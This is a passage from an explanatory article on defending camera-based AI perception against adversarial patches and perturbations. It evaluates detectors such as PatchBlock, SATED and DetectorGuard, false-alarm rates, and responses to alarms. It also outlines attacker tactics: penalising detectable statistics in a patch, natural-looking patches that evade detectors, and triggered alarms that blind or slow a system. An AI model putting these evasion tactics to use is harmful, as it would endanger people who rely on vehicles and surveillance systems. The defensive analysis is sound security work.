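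The measure in the second stage is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one pixel tells you about another. For two neighbouring pixels that are each black half the time and white half the time, it is 1 bit if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values where there was a patch. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, instead of the whole image, cut the calculation time from about 250 milliseconds to 60 on the laptop.

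An isolation forest then finds the unusual chunks. It splits the data repeatedly and counts how many splits it takes to separate each item from the rest. Among the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50, a single split anywhere between 3 and 50 isolates the 50, but separating a 2 from the others takes more. The standard method splits at random, while PatchBlock looks for splits that divide the data into clearly different groups, so it needs fewer.

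In its last stage, PatchBlock writes each suspicious chunk as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and drops the weakest. The researchers kept 85% to 90% of the information, and removing the rest was enough to disrupt the patches they tested. Because the method selects a fixed share of the chunks, it alters part of every frame without determining whether an attack is under way.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with Brown and colleagues' patch.

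| Computer | Accuracy, no patch | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock | PatchBlock's time | Classifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |
| Jetson Orin | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 0.20 s | 0.06 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 0.32 s | 0.07 s |

Across the three classifiers tested, PatchBlock took between 2 and 5.5 times as long as the classifier itself. It was still faster than Jedi, taking 0.32 seconds per image compared with Jedi's 1.13, and it used about a third of the energy. With the object detector YOLOv4, which takes larger images, PatchBlock needed 0.33 seconds on the laptop and 1.38 on the Orin Nano. In that test it raised the score for finding people from 14.28% to 92.86%. Those percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

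Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they test only standard attacks. An attacker might do much better by adding a penalty for unusual mutual information to the patch's objective.

### Why working in parallel does not shorten the delay

PatchBlock can clean one frame on the ordinary processor while the graphics processor classifies the one before. This raises the number of frames the system handles per second, but each frame still has to pass through both stages. If they take $t_1$ and $t_2$ seconds, then

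$$\text{delay} = t_1 + t_2, \qquad \text{frames per second} = \frac{1}{\max(t_1, t_2)}.$$

On the laptop, with $t_1$ = 0.074 and $t_2$ = 0.018 seconds, the system processes 13.5 frames per second, compared with 10.9 if it finished each frame before starting the next. Each frame takes 92 milliseconds to process either way.

To keep both processors busy, Chattopadhyay and colleagues clean two to four frames together. Suppose four frames take no longer than one because each has its own processor core. The laptop could then clean 54 frames per second, more than the camera supplies. But the first frame of each group waits 100 milliseconds for the fourth to arrive, so its result comes 192 milliseconds after the camera recorded it. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. If the defence takes 30 seconds, the car travels more than 400 metres. Adding computers would not shorten that delay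 unless they could share the work on a single frame.

A system can also check only some frames. If it checks one in ten at 30 frames per second, a patch that stays in view for two seconds still appears in six checked frames. A perturbation inserted into a single frame goes unchecked nine times out of ten, although one wrong frame does little harm to a system that combines its results over time.

### How many alarms are real?

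A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack detector would raise 1,080 false alarms in that hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Many of the detector results described earlier allow a false-positive rate of 5%.

How far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one frame in a million is attacked and that the attack detector catches 90% of those frames. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

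$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 10^{-6}}{0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.00009,$$

or about one in 11,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, on the generous assumption that the attack detector always catches 90% of attacks.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
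| 5% | 5,400 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 108 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | About 1 in 2 |

An ordinary test set is too small to establish a rate as low as the one in the last row. If a detector raises no alarm on 1,000 clean images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or more than 300 false alarms an hour. Showing that the rate is at most 0.0001%, at the same confidence, would take three million unrelated clean frames without an alarm.

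Defences that locate patches can make a second kind of error by flagging a harmless part of an image that does contain a patch. Jing, Wang and colleagues counted such errors for five defences in *False Positives Matter*. To ignore small slips at a patch's edge, they counted an image only if the wrongly flagged area was more than a tenth of the correctly flagged area. These are their results for a patch that looks like a flower.

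| Defence | Patches found | Attacked images with harmless areas flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% | 6% |
| Jedi | 5% | 15% |
| PAD | 55% | 88% |
| NutNet | 85% | 99.7% |
| SATED | 85% | 1% |

SAC and Jedi raised few false alarms here because they flagged little. PAD and NutNet found many more of the patches but also removed things such as faces and shop windows. Object detectors could still find the pedestrians afterwards, so this damage barely lowered the usual precision score, though it would matter to a guard who needs to see a face. These rates come from attacked images, so they cannot be used directly in the hourly calculation, but faces and shop windows are just as common in clean frames.

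### Waiting for several alarms in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when three frames in a row are flagged. If errors in successive frames were independent, a 1% false-positive rate would become 0.01³, or one in a million, and the 1,080 false alarms an hour would fall to about 0.1. Waiting for two more frames adds only 67 milliseconds. A patch that stays in view would still be caught, since a detector that flags 90% of attacked frames would soon flag three in a row.

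Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a car passes 36 posters in an hour, each in view for one second, and the attack detector flags every frame that shows one. At 30 frames per second, this produces 36 × 30 = 1,080 false alarms, the same 1% as before. Because they come in unbroken runs of 30, the rule of three still leaves 36 separate incidents. If a fixed camera faces a poster, the detector raises an alarm in every frame until someone takes the poster down or sets the system to ignore that part of the picture, where an attacker could then place a patch undetected.

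Waiting for more frames removes errors caused by things that change from frame to frame, such as sensor noise, but does little about errors caused by the scene.

### How the two kinds of attack behave over time

A faint perturbation is computed for the pixels of one frame, so it no longer matches the object when the camera moves and the object lies on different pixels. An attacker with access to the video would need a new perturbation for each frame and may not be able to compute them fast enough. If the attack works in some frames and fails in others, the label changes between frames, and a system that compares labels over time can detect this.

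A universal perturbation avoids this problem but leaves a different trace, because it stays fixed to the pixel grid while the scene moves behind it. Suppose the values at one pixel vary by about 50 steps from frame to frame in video from a moving car, and the perturbation always adds 8. Averaging 900 unrelated frames shrinks the variation to 50/√900, or about 1.7, so the 8 stands out. At 30 frames per second, 900 frames take 30 seconds, but a real system would need longer because successive frames resemble one another. The attacker could also make averaging less effective by switching between several patterns. Averaging is much weaker with a fixed camera, because the background is also still.

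A patch moves with whatever it is attached to in the scene. Ma and colleagues filmed a printed patch that hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of the frames, but from Faster R-CNN in only 36% to 43%.

These two results call for different checks. Faster R-CNN would tend to lose and regain the person from frame to frame. If frames were independent, a patch that works 42% of the time would hide someone for ten consecutive frames only about once in 6,000 attempts. Real frames are not independent, so longer gaps are likely, but a tracker that stores earlier detections could bridge many of them. Against YOLOv3 indoors, where the patch worked 99% of the time, the same calculation gives a 90% chance of hiding someone for all ten frames. If the patch is already showing when its wearer walks into view, the system has no earlier detection to compare with and reports an empty corridor in every frame,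 so checking for consistency between frames would not reveal the attack.

### Checking one source of information against another

A patch can stay consistent over time, so a defender may do better to compare the model's output with something the patch does not control, such as a second model. Ma and colleagues describe DetectorGuard, which looks for signs of an object where the object detector reported nothing and raises an alert if it finds any. This works well against patches that hide objects, because the patch has to fool both models.

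A defence can also check a suspected patch against the rest of the picture. "False Positives Matter", by Jing and colleagues, proposes SATED, which gives a multimodal language model a written description of adversarial patches and has it scan the image for them. The model checks whether the content of each suspicious area is related to its surroundings and, if it is, reassesses the area. A second model then outlines the remaining suspicious areas, and an image generator fills them in.

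SATED's step that considers the surroundings helped only a little. Without it, the share of images in which SATED flagged harmless areas rose from 4.9% to 5.2% for one patch and from 0.3% to 1.7% for another, so most of its low error rate comes from the language model's general judgement. In two published examples, SATED's explanations mention that the patches look superimposed on the photograph, which a patch printed on a shirt would not. On APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, SATED reduced the share of successful attacks on Faster R-CNN from 8.0% to 2.25%, nearly the same as NutNet's 2.29%, while flagging far fewer harmless areas than NutNet.

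Running three large models in sequence is also unlikely to fit into 33 milliseconds. SATED could check a frame that a faster method had already flagged, but not every frame.

Attackers can try to make a patch match its surroundings. PAD looks for areas that differ from the rest of the image in meaning and appearance. Zheng and colleagues tested it with a patch constrained to match its surroundings in both respects, and PAD still worked fairly well. Jing and colleagues report that an attack designed against SATED had almost no effect, but they give no details. Neither result rules out a better attack, and a patch that looks natural where it is, such as a picture on a T-shirt, may evade detection without any special design.

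A different type of sensor gives more independent evidence. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so a flat print on a jacket does not change the person's measured shape. If the camera system detects an empty road but the lidar detects an object the size of a person ten metres ahead, there are grounds to brake even if the cause of the conflict is unknown. But lidar cannot detect the number printed on a speed limit sign, so a map would be a better check there. Sensor readings can also conflict without an attack, for example because of steam or a drifting plastic bag, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

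A second sensor of the same type may add little. The projected pattern in the University of Florida test misled a two-camera system because both cameras captured it.

### What to do after an alarm

The best response depends on what the system controls and how often the alarm is wrong.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Weakness during a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the frame | One lost frame | A patch that stays in view blinds the system |
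| Mask or repair the region | Harmless content disappears | The object under the patch may stay hidden |
| Slow down | Lost time, and a risk from traffic behind | The wrong answer remains |
| Hand over to a person | Attention, and eventually trust | The person may react too late |
| Consult another sensor | A little computation | The other sensor may not measure what matters |

Rejecting suspected adversarial images suits a website that accepts uploads, where a wrongly refused user can try another picture. On a live camera, it fails against attacks that persist across frames. At 30 frames per second, a patch in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, and a system that rejects them all has no usable input for that time. Ma and colleagues therefore prefer repairing the image, so that the model always has an input.

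After removing a patch, a defence has to fill the gap. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and generated filling and found little difference overall, which favours black because it takes almost no time. But Jing and colleagues found that, with SATED, generated filling scored only 1.5 points higher than black for one patch and 13 points higher for another. Generated filling may be worth the extra time when the patch covers the object that the system is looking for.

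Slowing down gives a car more time and more frames before it reaches whatever is ahead. A car can reasonably slow down for an alarm that sounds once a month, but it cannot do so for one that sounds 1,080 times an hour.

Metzen and colleagues suggested handing control to a human. If a driver needs three seconds to look up and understand the road, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. A guard in a control room has more time and can usually see what the object is, whether the attack is faint or visible. The guard can attribute the alarm to a strange printed pattern, but a faint perturbation leaves the picture looking normal, so the guard may conclude that the attack detector is faulty.

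A system can combine these responses by running a fast check on every frame and a slow check only on the frames that the fast one flags. If the fast check flags 1% of clean frames, a method as slow as DISPATCH takes about six minutes to examine the 1,080 frames flagged each hour. The slow check also removes many of the fast check's false alarms if the two make mistakes on different images.

### Alarms triggered on purpose

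An attacker can disrupt a system with any printed patch that sets off its alarm, including a well-known one that every defence recognises. In the NIST taxonomy, this is an attack on availability. What the attacker gains depends on how the system responds to the alarm. A camera that rejects suspicious frames is left without usable images, and a car that slows down can be made to obstruct traffic.

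Masking lets an attacker choose more precisely what the system misses. A defence that removes areas of dense texture could remove a real stop sign if someone surrounds the sign's lettering with such a texture. The object detector would then miss a sign it had been detecting correctly.

An attacker can also try to slow detection down. In the two-stage system, a print that makes the fast check flag every frame would send 30 frames a second to the slow check, which would need 9.6 seconds to process them. PatchCleanser has a similar weakness, because it starts its second round of masks only when the predictions from the first round disagree. In the banana example, the sticker raised the number of views from 36 to 108. Engineers therefore have to plan for the slowest case, since an attacker can choose when it happens.

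Repeated alarms also affect people. If someone sets off a camera's alarm every evening for a week and the guard sees nothing each time, the guard may no longer look on the eighth evening.
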